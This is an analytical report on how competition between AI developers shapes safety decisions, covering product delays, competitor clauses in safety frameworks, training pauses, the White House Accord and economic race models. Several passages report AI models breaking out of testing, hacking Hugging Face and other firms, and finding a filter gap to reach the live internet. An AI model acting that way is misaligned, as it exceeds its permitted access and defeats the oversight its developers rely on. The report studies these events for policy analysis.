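Apple also had a secure user base. In June 2024 it announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that could use personal information and take actions in apps. In March 2025 it postponed the new Siri because it was not reliable enough. ChatGPT and its competitors were improving quickly, but people rarely change phones to get a better assistant. The delay is only modest evidence of caution about safety, since the product did not yet work properly. Some customers sued over the delay because Apple had already advertised the feature.

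OpenAI has less to fall back on, yet it postponed a feature that competitors already offered. Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December. The company then delayed this "adult mode" until 2026 while it improved its software for estimating users' ages. By then the Raine family and others were suing it, and giving a child access to sexual content would have made its legal position worse. In March 2026 OpenAI postponed the feature again to focus on work it considered more important. Only the first delay is evidence that a company can put a safeguard ahead of matching its rivals.

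Legal and political pressure was even more obvious in August 2026, when OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had hacked other companies and that 15 Republican state attorneys general had told the company it might have broken the law. Members of Congress were also demanding answers. OpenAI said it was strengthening its security. This release delay was separate from the company's pauses in training that year.

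Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before any comparable scandal. The model was unusually good at hacking, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and some important ones could use Mythos in the meantime, so it lost less from the restriction than a company that depends on consumers would have. Anthropic was not copying anyone. Its decision fits the 2013 race model, in which a team with a comfortable lead can be careful and still win, better than it fits any theory of imitation.

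These companies waited for different reasons. Microsoft and Apple could delay with little risk because their user bases were secure, while OpenAI faced the threat of lawsuits if it moved too quickly. Bad publicity mainly made both kinds of firm act sooner than they otherwise might have. All of them were large or well funded, and a start-up with a few months' money left may not be able to wait even if its managers want to.

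### Why a list of failures can mislead

Most of these cases are known because something went wrong. Suppose companies launch 200 AI features, of which 160 are copies and 40 are original, and 10 per cent of each kind cause a scandal. Readers would see news of 16 scandals about copied features and 4 about original ones, while the other 144 copies would attract no attention. They could easily conclude that copying is dangerous, although copies in this example are exactly as safe as originals.

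Incident databases have the same limitation. The OECD's database has entries for Sora's deepfakes and for the flaws in Recall, described in OECD's *Microsoft's AI-Powered Recall Feature Still Exposes Sensitive User Data Despite Security Overhaul* (2026). It is useful for studying harms, but would not normally include a copied feature that harmed nobody. Lawsuits make the imbalance worse because they bring out internal messages from companies accused of causing harm, while messages in which a manager resisted pressure to match a rival usually stay private. Even the cases of waiting are a biased sample, because they involve famous companies that had announced their plans, and outsiders don't know about features that a firm quietly dropped.

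A better study would compile a complete list of features before anyone looked at how they turned out. Researchers could use release notes and internal plans to list every AI feature that the ten largest developers released or cancelled between 2022 and 2026. People who did not know the outcomes would decide which features were copies. For each feature, the researchers would record how much safety testing the company had planned, how much it did, and whether a rival launched something similar during the tests.

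If tests planned for eight weeks lasted seven weeks on average when no rival launched and five when one did, the two-week difference would be a first estimate of the effect of a rival's launch. It could mislead, because rivals tend to launch in fashionable markets where every company is already hurrying. Surprise launches would give a cleaner comparison, because a company could not have planned for them. Researchers could see whether it then shortened its remaining tests. Features that had finished testing a week before the launch would serve as a check, since the launch could not have affected their tests.

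The study would have to count the checks a company completed as well as time them. It would also need far more than six or seven cases. If the length of tests had a standard deviation of three weeks, researchers would need about 140 features with a rival launch and 140 without one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-week difference. They would need more if features from the same company tended to resemble one another. Companies rarely publish their testing schedules, so a regulator or an auditor with confidential access would probably have to collect the data.

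## 2025 to 2026: safety rules that depend on rivals

Several AI developers have published policies for handling the dangers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The harms these policies address are far larger than those of a chatbot that flirts with teenagers. Some of the policies contain what this report calls a competitor clause, which lets the company change its safeguards because of what rivals do. These clauses put in writing a competitive pressure that otherwise shows up mostly in leaks and lawsuits.

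### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and as Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

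The clause lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires for a High or Critical capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a system with that capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

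OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and it would work if companies could see one another's safeguards accurately. Suppose companies A and B both have safeguards worth 10, but many of these are secret, so each company underestimates the other's by 2. A thinks B is at 8 and lowers its own to 8.5. B now thinks A is at 6.5 and goes down to 7. A then thinks B is at 5 and goes down to 5.5. Each company believes it is still the more careful of the two, but with accurate information neither would have lowered its safeguards. The condition therefore depends heavily on the words "rigorously confirm", which the framework does not define. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of the new version, mentions only systems that a rival releases, but the framework itself also covers systems that a rival has merely developed, which would be even harder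 to check.

The condition about overall risk has a similar weakness. If one careless release creates a 10 per cent chance of a terrible attack, each of five other companies could add 2 percentage points and call its contribution too small to matter, though together they would double the risk. At OpenAI, the company's leaders make the decision and don't need any outsider to agree. An internal advisory group makes recommendations to them, and a committee of the board oversees them.

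Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI invoking the clause. When the advisory group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from similar models that other companies have released. OpenAI could therefore accept a weaker safeguard without making the announcement that the clause requires. It promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact parts of it.

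Fortune reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI is not known to have used it. In 2026 the company was tightening its safeguards, and in *Path to Astra* it rated a model, Astra, Critical for the first time because of its hacking ability. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had already decided the framework no longer suited the systems it was building.

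OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, has no competitor clause. If the remaining risk from a model is too high, OpenAI cannot release it until further measures reduce that risk, whatever rivals have done. This limits how far the company could lower its safeguards in practice.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

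Anthropic changed its policy more openly. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise.

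Firstpost reported that Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. One executive told Time that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The new policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Time reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The promise suits a company with a large lead, as in the 2013 race model, but it offers the least protection when two companies are level and the pressure to hurry is greatest. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times and kept the appendix.

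This meets the definition of corner-cutting because Anthropic loosened a safeguard that its own rules had required. The company gave competition as a reason, which is better evidence of rivals' influence than exists for most of the copied features. However, a company may blame its rivals to avoid admitting that a promise had become inconvenient. Anthropic was not copying a feature, and no product is known to be less safe because of the change. Two months later, it restricted Mythos Preview, though it had not promised to do so.

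Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, made its 2025 framework conditional on rivals more broadly than OpenAI did. It recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's February 2025 framework depends on rivals less directly. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe and could not be made safe enough. If a competitor's model already made the same catastrophe possible, Meta could argue that its own was no longer unique. The framework covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A separate document, which Reuters exposed in 2025, governed what Meta's chatbots could say to children.

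### What one company's restraint achieves

The best argument for a competitor clause is that one company's restraint may achieve very little. Suppose there are five equally capable models, and four refuse to help with a cyberattack. The attacker uses the fifth, and the attack is about as easy as if none had refused. The four careful companies have paid for their safeguards and may have lost customers to the careless one, which then has more money to build its next model. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all the companies were careful, but a company gains little by being careful alone.

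This argument is much weaker for consumer products. Suppose teenagers are spread evenly across five companion chatbots, and four of the chatbots reliably refuse sexual role-play. Those four protect 80 per cent of the teenagers, whatever the fifth does. Some teenagers will look for the lenient chatbot, as some drivers looked for lenient garages in New York, but many will use whatever is already in their messaging app. A competitor's weak age check is therefore a poor reason for a company to weaken its own.

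The argument is also weak when the danger comes from the model itself. If a company's model breaks out of a test and hacks a stranger's computer, a rival's carelessness doesn't make the hack less harmful.

The main objection to competitor clauses, even those covering weapons and cyberattacks, is that each company can cite the others to justify lowering its standards. OpenAI can point to a careless competitor, a third company can point to OpenAI's lower standard, and nobody has to take responsibility for the result. The clauses may also give a company more reason to prepare to loosen its own safeguards, because it knows its rivals have reserved the right to loosen theirs.

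One company's restraint can also influence the law. GovAI notes that the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for California's and New York's AI safety laws and for the European Union's AI Act. A legislator can more easily require a precaution that a successful company already takes. If every company makes its precautions conditional, legislators and courts lose an example of what is feasible.

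### OpenAI pauses on its own

In 2026, OpenAI tested whether a leading company could slow down alone. In July it disclosed that one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had since paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

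OpenAI also began to monitor its most capable models' activity more closely, which takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity itself. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

A month later, an agent meant to search only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's filters and reached the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI has since kept frontier training off the live internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

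The pauses contradict the strongest claims about competition. Semafor reported early in 2026 that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Within months, OpenAI slowed down on its own, without that help. Anthropic didn't join it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it had no need to slow down.

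OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to stop, though. Its own models had attacked other organisations, and lawmakers were demanding action. In the testing game, this corresponds to a sharp rise in c, the company's own loss from weak safeguards. Each pause also lasted only a few weeks, which limited the lateness penalty. A company might behave very differently if it had to pause for a year over a danger that had not yet embarrassed it.

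The pauses also came after the failures. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. If so, OpenAI cut corners before it slowed down, although Basu does not indicate that a rival was the reason. The pause in training its most capable models did not stop OpenAI from releasing consumer features. The report came out during its annual developer conference, where it launched a range of new products, including a personal assistant.

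### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on how the leading companies could slow down without any of them falling far behind. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) describes his proposals. The first was that each company give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the others, and Altman said OpenAI would follow.

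This would address the main weakness of the competitor clause. Evaluators inside both companies could tell each company whether the other had weakened its safeguards, which could prevent the kind of mistaken downward spiral described above. But the companies would have to let the evaluators share what they learned, and the evaluators' independence is uncertain. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said the measure would remain voluntary and under the companies' control until they settled and published the details.

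Amodei also wanted the leading companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress, with help from democratic governments. Internationally, he proposed a series of agreements in order of difficulty:

- a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- tests of each country's models before release
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that can develop better versions of themselves
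- a substantial slowdown, or even a pause, in AI development overall.

He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. In a race model, everyone can slow down by the same amount without changing who wins. But each company gains if only the others slow down.

Altman and Musk also called for slower development. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", though he expected progress to remain rapid. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were privately discussing an industry body to set common safety standards, according to *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (International Business Times, 2026), which cites The Information. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for shared rules on when development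 should slow or stop.

Some critics doubted the companies' motives. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would set the rules for everyone. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, points out that the big US laboratories were warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, were eroding their commercial lead. A company can be right about a danger and still benefit from rules that hold back its competitors, so the proposals should be judged by what they would require and of whom.

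Joint action also carries a legal risk, because antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could look like that. Amodei wanted the US government to grant the leading companies a waiver, which Gomez opposed. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, also known as SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

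Public statements are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because several executives can independently reach the same opinion, and OpenAI's August pause came before Amodei's essay. But the suit may discourage cooperation. A promise to share test results carries less legal risk than a promise to delay a launch until a competitor is ready. Companies that fear further suits may therefore avoid agreeing to delays, which would do more to reduce the pressure to hurry than sharing results would.

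### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu describes it as a deliberately light-touch, one-page pact. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it.

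The lack of a penalty matters because an audit alone leaves it profitable to shorten a test. In the testing game, a firm gained 1 unit by shortening its test, whatever its rival did. If auditors catch half of all shortened tests, shortening becomes unprofitable only if a firm loses more than 2 units when caught. Under the Accord, that loss would have to come from embarrassment, lost customers or the fear of stricter laws. Embarrassment can hurt a firm only if the public learns what the auditors found.

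The Accord may still help companies that want to be careful. When customers punish the less careful firm, credible audits could give each firm enough confidence that its rival will test. A race model published in 2026 examines the Accord in more detail.

Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The Accord mentions possible future laws, but Trump had recently ruled out "putting on brakes", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

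The Accord covers frontier models, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Microsoft, Snap and the companion start-ups did not sign it. Meta did, but an audit of whether a model could help build a weapon would probably not check whether a companion chatbot had parental controls.

### Rules that reach consumer features

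Most of these measures were not meant for ordinary consumer harms. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a harm is severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In 2025 the company removed persuasion from the framework because it did not fit that definition, and said it would address persuasion through other policies. The company's legal framework has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident, but that still excludes the death of one man on his way to meet a chatbot.

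The table applies each measure to the example of Meta's companion chatbots.

| Measure | Main concern | Who enforces it | Would it cover a companion's sexual role-play with a child? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies | Catastrophes | The company | No |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Models that hack or escape control | The company | No |
| Amodei's proposals | Advanced AI that progresses too fast to control | Companies at first, then governments | Probably not |
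| White House Accord | Frontier models | Companies, with outside evaluators | Probably not |
| California's bill SB 1119 | Children who use companion chatbots | The state | Yes |
| Liability lawsuits | Harm to users or the public | Courts | Yes, usually after the harm |

SB 1119, which California's legislature had passed by September 2026, would require companion chatbots to have protections for minors, including age checks, parental controls and independent audits. Lehane endorsed the bill and said it built on measures OpenAI had already advanced through its own products. OpenAI therefore has the same interest in binding its rivals as Meta had when it called on TikTok and YouTube to join its settlement.

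A law of this kind raises c, because a company that leaves out the age check risks punishment. It also lowers L, because every competitor in the state has to build the check too, so a careful company loses less time relative to the others. Zuckerberg could not have treated parental controls as optional under such a law, however much he feared missing the next Snapchat or TikTok.

A lawsuit mainly raises c. The $375 million verdict against Meta in New Mexico was about its social apps, but it gave every company with young users a reason to expect higher costs from weak protections. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Huamani and Chan that a coordinated slowdown was "highly unrealistic" and suggested holding AI companies more responsible for the risks they create. Unlike a slowdown, this doesn't require rivals to trust one another.

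Liability works slowly, however. New Mexico's case took more than two years to reach a verdict, and by then several new kinds of AI product had reached the market. Managers who believe a platform shift will be over in a year may accept the risk of a judgment several years away. Child-safety laws can take effect sooner, but they cover only the products and people they name. SB 1119 would not protect an adult whose browser agent follows a hidden command or who trusts a chatbot's bad medical advice.

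## 2026: race models in which rivals can catch up

In the race models of the 2010s, a firm that lost could do nothing about it. In the models economists developed in 2026, a firm that is behind may catch up, a leader may wait for it, and one firm's discoveries may reach all the others. Most of these models concern AI powerful enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe, so they apply only loosely to a chatbot in a messaging app. But they show how the ease of catching up changes a firm's incentive to hurry, which matters for any firm that copies its rivals.

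### More firms, less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power, between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance that AGI, once built, ruins everyone, but it slows the firm down and makes it less likely to be first.

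Their main result is that when the same total resources are split among more firms (fragmentation), each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. Six small firms would therefore move faster in total than two large ones with the same combined resources, and AGI would be more dangerous when it came.

The model also has a critical market size, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define as the number of firms above which a firm expects to lose, rather than gain, from achieving AGI. All the firms still race above this size. The critical size depends on the firms' expected gains and losses, so it is not one number that applies to every industry.

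In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains why firms would run a race they expect to regret. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. Suppose, with invented figures, that AGI is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and so many firms are racing that the chance of catastrophe is 60 per cent. The winner can then expect −20 (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100). A firm that stays out faces the same danger but can't win the prize, so it expects −60. A firm that races expects something between −60 and −20, depending on how likely it is to win. Every firm would be better off if nobody raced, because each would then get zero.

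Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a race larger than the critical size, it also adds to the danger. In a smaller race, it can make AGI safer, because developers spend some of the extra resources on safety. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the danger in a market with two or three developers.

Consumer AI fits the first half of this model better than the second. Engineers rushing out a copy cannot also build its safeguards, and several companies were rushing at once in early 2023. But a company that declines to build a companion chatbot does not suffer when a rival's chatbot harms a teenager, so it has no reason to join a race it expects to lose money on.

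### When a leader can afford to slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, has only two firms but lets them react to each other. At every moment each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. Safety research advances by itself at a fixed speed, g, slower than racing. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, and it would permanently end both firms' profits.

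Until then, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh compare racing, in which both firms always go at full speed, with pacing, in which two level firms advance only as fast as safety research does. Under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may pause to let it.

Whether each of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value as it has under the real, changing risk. The middle column uses values from one of the paper's examples, where α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5.

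| Effective hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing; two level firms cannot keep pacing |
| Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), or 0.5 in the example. If the hazard is smaller than that, neither firm will hold back. The upper limit applies to a leader whose rival always races. Slowing to a safe speed reduces the leader's own growth by (1 − g)α, or 1 in the example, so the leader will slow down only if the hazard it avoids is larger.

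Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Both prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In the paper's example, the hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. If its rival always races, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit by slowing until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 by racing throughout. This difference of under 2 per cent is enough to keep both firms racing.

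The earlier *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, the size of the catastrophe does not deter anyone, because it appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when a firm compares deploying now with deploying later. The two models differ on whether a firm can make the world safer by slowing down. If the catastrophe is equally likely whoever goes first, a firm has no reason to let its rival go first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up.

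### Why hidden progress matters

Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they are building. In a second version of the model, a rival sees a new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag. A firm that had promised to pace could race in secret throughout that lag and would keep its lead even if the rival then raced too.

Pacing fails however short the lag is when the hazard is below the lower limit, can survive any lag when the hazard is above the upper limit, and can survive only a short lag in between. With the growth rates above, the discount rate of 3 from the same example and a constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest workable lag of about 0.61 units of time. In that time a cheat can gain a lead that raises its profit by about 84 per cent, so pacing in this example tolerates a good deal of secrecy.

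The paper suggests that placing outside evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposed in September 2026, could shorten the lag. Companies face a similar problem with product launches. They know little about a rival's next chatbot, and a manager who fears the worst may assume that it is nearly ready.

In the model, only the leader's capability creates risk, so a follower can race to catch up without endangering anyone. In feature imitation, the follower can create risk too. When Twitter copied Clubhouse, it exposed a much larger audience to the same abuse. For consumer features, the follower's haste may matter more than the leader's.

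### When firms cannot see a rival stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, consider two firms that advance their technology at the same speed and each choose only when to stop for good. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on the more advanced technology. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone, and they continue to earn from what they have already built.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a definite end. A firm that takes one more step while its rival stands still raises its profit by some percentage but runs some extra risk of disaster. Neither firm goes past the point where that risk outweighs the gain, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it and stop too. Competition can still take the technology further than a monopolist would.

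The race may never reach that end point if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In one of the paper's examples, racing brings disaster after one unit of time on average. Stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit, and racing forever is worth only about 1.2 times. Even so, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium if each would take more than 15 units, on average, to learn that the other had stopped. A firm that stopped alone would fall behind, and disaster would probably come before its rival noticed. That delay is 15 times the average time to disaster, so in this example an endless race between rational firms requires extremely slow news.

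When news arrives faster, the firms do stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first, so they overshoot the safe point. If monitoring is reasonably fast, the upper limit on the average overshoot shrinks roughly in line with the delay in news.

Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that are unsure whether a rival is sensible or of a type that never stops. If a firm thinks the second type very likely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, the two can agree to stop on the same date, but faster news can undermine that agreement. In the example, when each firm sees only an 8 per cent chance that its rival is sensible, they can still stop together if news takes three units of time to arrive. If it takes one unit, each would rather keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so the agreement collapses. Once news takes less than about 0.56 units, a firm is willing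 to stop first, because a sensible rival will soon follow.

News of a decision not to launch a product spreads especially slowly, because companies rarely announce such decisions. Rivals see only the firms that went ahead, and may conclude that everyone is racing.

### Why Gan's three labs take 18 months instead of 69

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds a quantitative model of a race among three laboratories. The race begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable, and keeps to that share throughout. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research, and the rest is used to serve customers.

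A lab's payoff has three parts, which Gan multiplies together:

chance that no lab causes a catastrophe × discount for arriving later × (value of the business + prize × chance of winning it)

The prize is commercial leadership, which a lab that arrives earlier is more likely, but not certain, to win. In the main case, a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. Going slower usually makes a catastrophe less likely, because safety researchers have more time to learn before each more powerful model arrives.

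The table compares the race with three alternatives.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

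The common rule is the single research share that would maximize the labs' joint payoff. It would nearly halt capability research, yet the labs would still finish in under six years, because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months.

Gan explains the racing speed by weighing a lab's gains and losses from one more month of delay. At racing speed, a month's delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the total risk accumulated along the way, by about 8.3 per cent. But a lab counts only its own third of that reduction, or just under 2.8 per cent. It also loses 0.25 per cent because its rewards come a month later and 2.5 per cent because its rivals become more likely to win the prize. The gain and the losses balance, so the lab has no reason to slow down.

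Multiplying each lab's loss by three gives the industry-wide saving needed to make every lab accept another month. Discounting and the hazard externality (the two-thirds of the risk that a lab ignores) together account for only 0.75 percentage points of the 8.3 per cent, so the contest for the prize must account for the other 7.5.

These numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the model's labs would spend 50 per cent on capability research. The split between 0.75 and 7.5 therefore shows only that if real labs race this hard, and if the danger is this great, discounting and the hazard externality are too weak to explain the racing. It does not prove that the prize drives real labs.

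The result weakens when the danger is smaller. If racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 per cent, and the externality accounts for more of the extra risk, on average, than the contest does. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 per cent, labs would race at least this hard even if speed did not improve their chance of winning the prize. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were between 5 and 10 per cent, though a race at full speed should be more dangerous than the futures those researchers were considering.

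If only one lab adopts the common rule's share, the other two slow from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, since rivals in their model slow down when a lab convincingly promises caution. In Gan's model, a small step back by one lab can make the others slow down, speed up or do nothing, depending on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business.

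Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. It would fall further if the labs did not respond to the extra safety by racing harder.

### Instant copying and slow copying

Gan's most useful result for feature imitation is that, under open source, labs acting purely in their own interest would slow down to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published each capability discovery immediately, all of them would work from one shared frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward, so each would weigh the full danger that its work adds.

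In practice, labs are less open than the model assumes. A lab that publishes its findings three months late has a three-month head start, which brings back some of the competition. Labs may also keep their best work private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who can read whatever is published.

A similar argument may apply to product features. If rivals can copy a feature the next day, a company gains little by launching first and loses little by finishing its tests first. The next table uses Gan's contest formula to show a leader's chance of winning when two rivals launch later, at the same time as each other. Early arrival matters as much in the middle column as in Gan's main case, half as much in the column to its left, and twice as much in the column to its right.

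| Imitation lag | Users switch easily | Gan's main case | Users tend to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 month | 34% | 35% | 37% |
| 3 months | 36% | 39% | 44% |
| 12 months | 44% | 55% | 75% |

A leader that expects copies within a month gains almost nothing by rushing, even if users tend to stay. If copying takes a year and users stay with the winner, being first more than doubles its chance of winning, so fear of being late makes sense. A company that believes in a platform shift believes it is in this situation, which is the bottom right corner of the table. In Gan's race, doubling the importance of early arrival makes the three labs spend all they can on capability research, and halving it cuts their research share from 50 to 8 per cent.

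This is an inference, because the payoff in Gan's model leaves out what labs earn by serving customers. A company that launches a chatbot feature mainly wants customers, and it can profit from them for years without winning any final prize.

In Gan's open-source case, discoveries reach everyone without effort, so nobody can gain by hurrying. But a platform has to work to copy a rival's feature, and how late it is depends on how much it hurries. By the same formula, an extra month of testing lowers a firm's chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points if it is level with two rivals, and by about 1 point if it is already a year behind. The follower's loss is a little smaller, but it still tempts the firm to shorten the test.

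The effect of copying also depends on what is copied. The labs in the open-source case share both capability and safety knowledge, but a platform that copies a design still has to build most of the safeguards itself. If the design takes weeks to copy and the safeguards take a year to build, fast imitation makes the leader more relaxed about its launch but gives the follower a product it cannot yet make safe.

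Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. They find that competition can distort this timing in either direction. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too soon, and this is more likely when their technologies are similar, as with the chatbots that Microsoft and Snap built on OpenAI's models. But a firm may also wait too long because, like a firm that copies for information, it can learn from its rivals' mistakes without suffering the consequences.

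### When competition pays for more safety

Competition can also raise spending on safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot to answer customers, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The model covers everyday errors like this one and excludes catastrophes.

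The supplier first decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then bargains with each business over the price of access. The businesses then decide how much extra safety training to pay for, and finally how much to sell. More training reduces accidents, which lowers the average cost of each sale. A business with lower costs can sell more, partly by taking customers from its competitors.

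The figures below apply Tsoy's profit formula to invented costs. Two similar businesses each earn 57.6. Better safety training would cut a business's costs by a quarter. The table shows what each business would earn before paying for that training, with Business A's profit listed first.

| | B does not invest | B invests |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not invest** | 57.6, 57.6 | 51.4, 86.0 |
| **A invests** | 86.0, 51.4 | 78.4, 78.4 |

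Suppose the training costs 25. Before subtracting that cost, A gains 28.4 by investing if B does not, and 27.0 if B does. Both gains exceed the cost, so A invests either way, and so does B. Each ends up with 53.4 after paying for the training, less than the 57.6 it started with. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but the selfish choice, investing in the training, is now the safer one.

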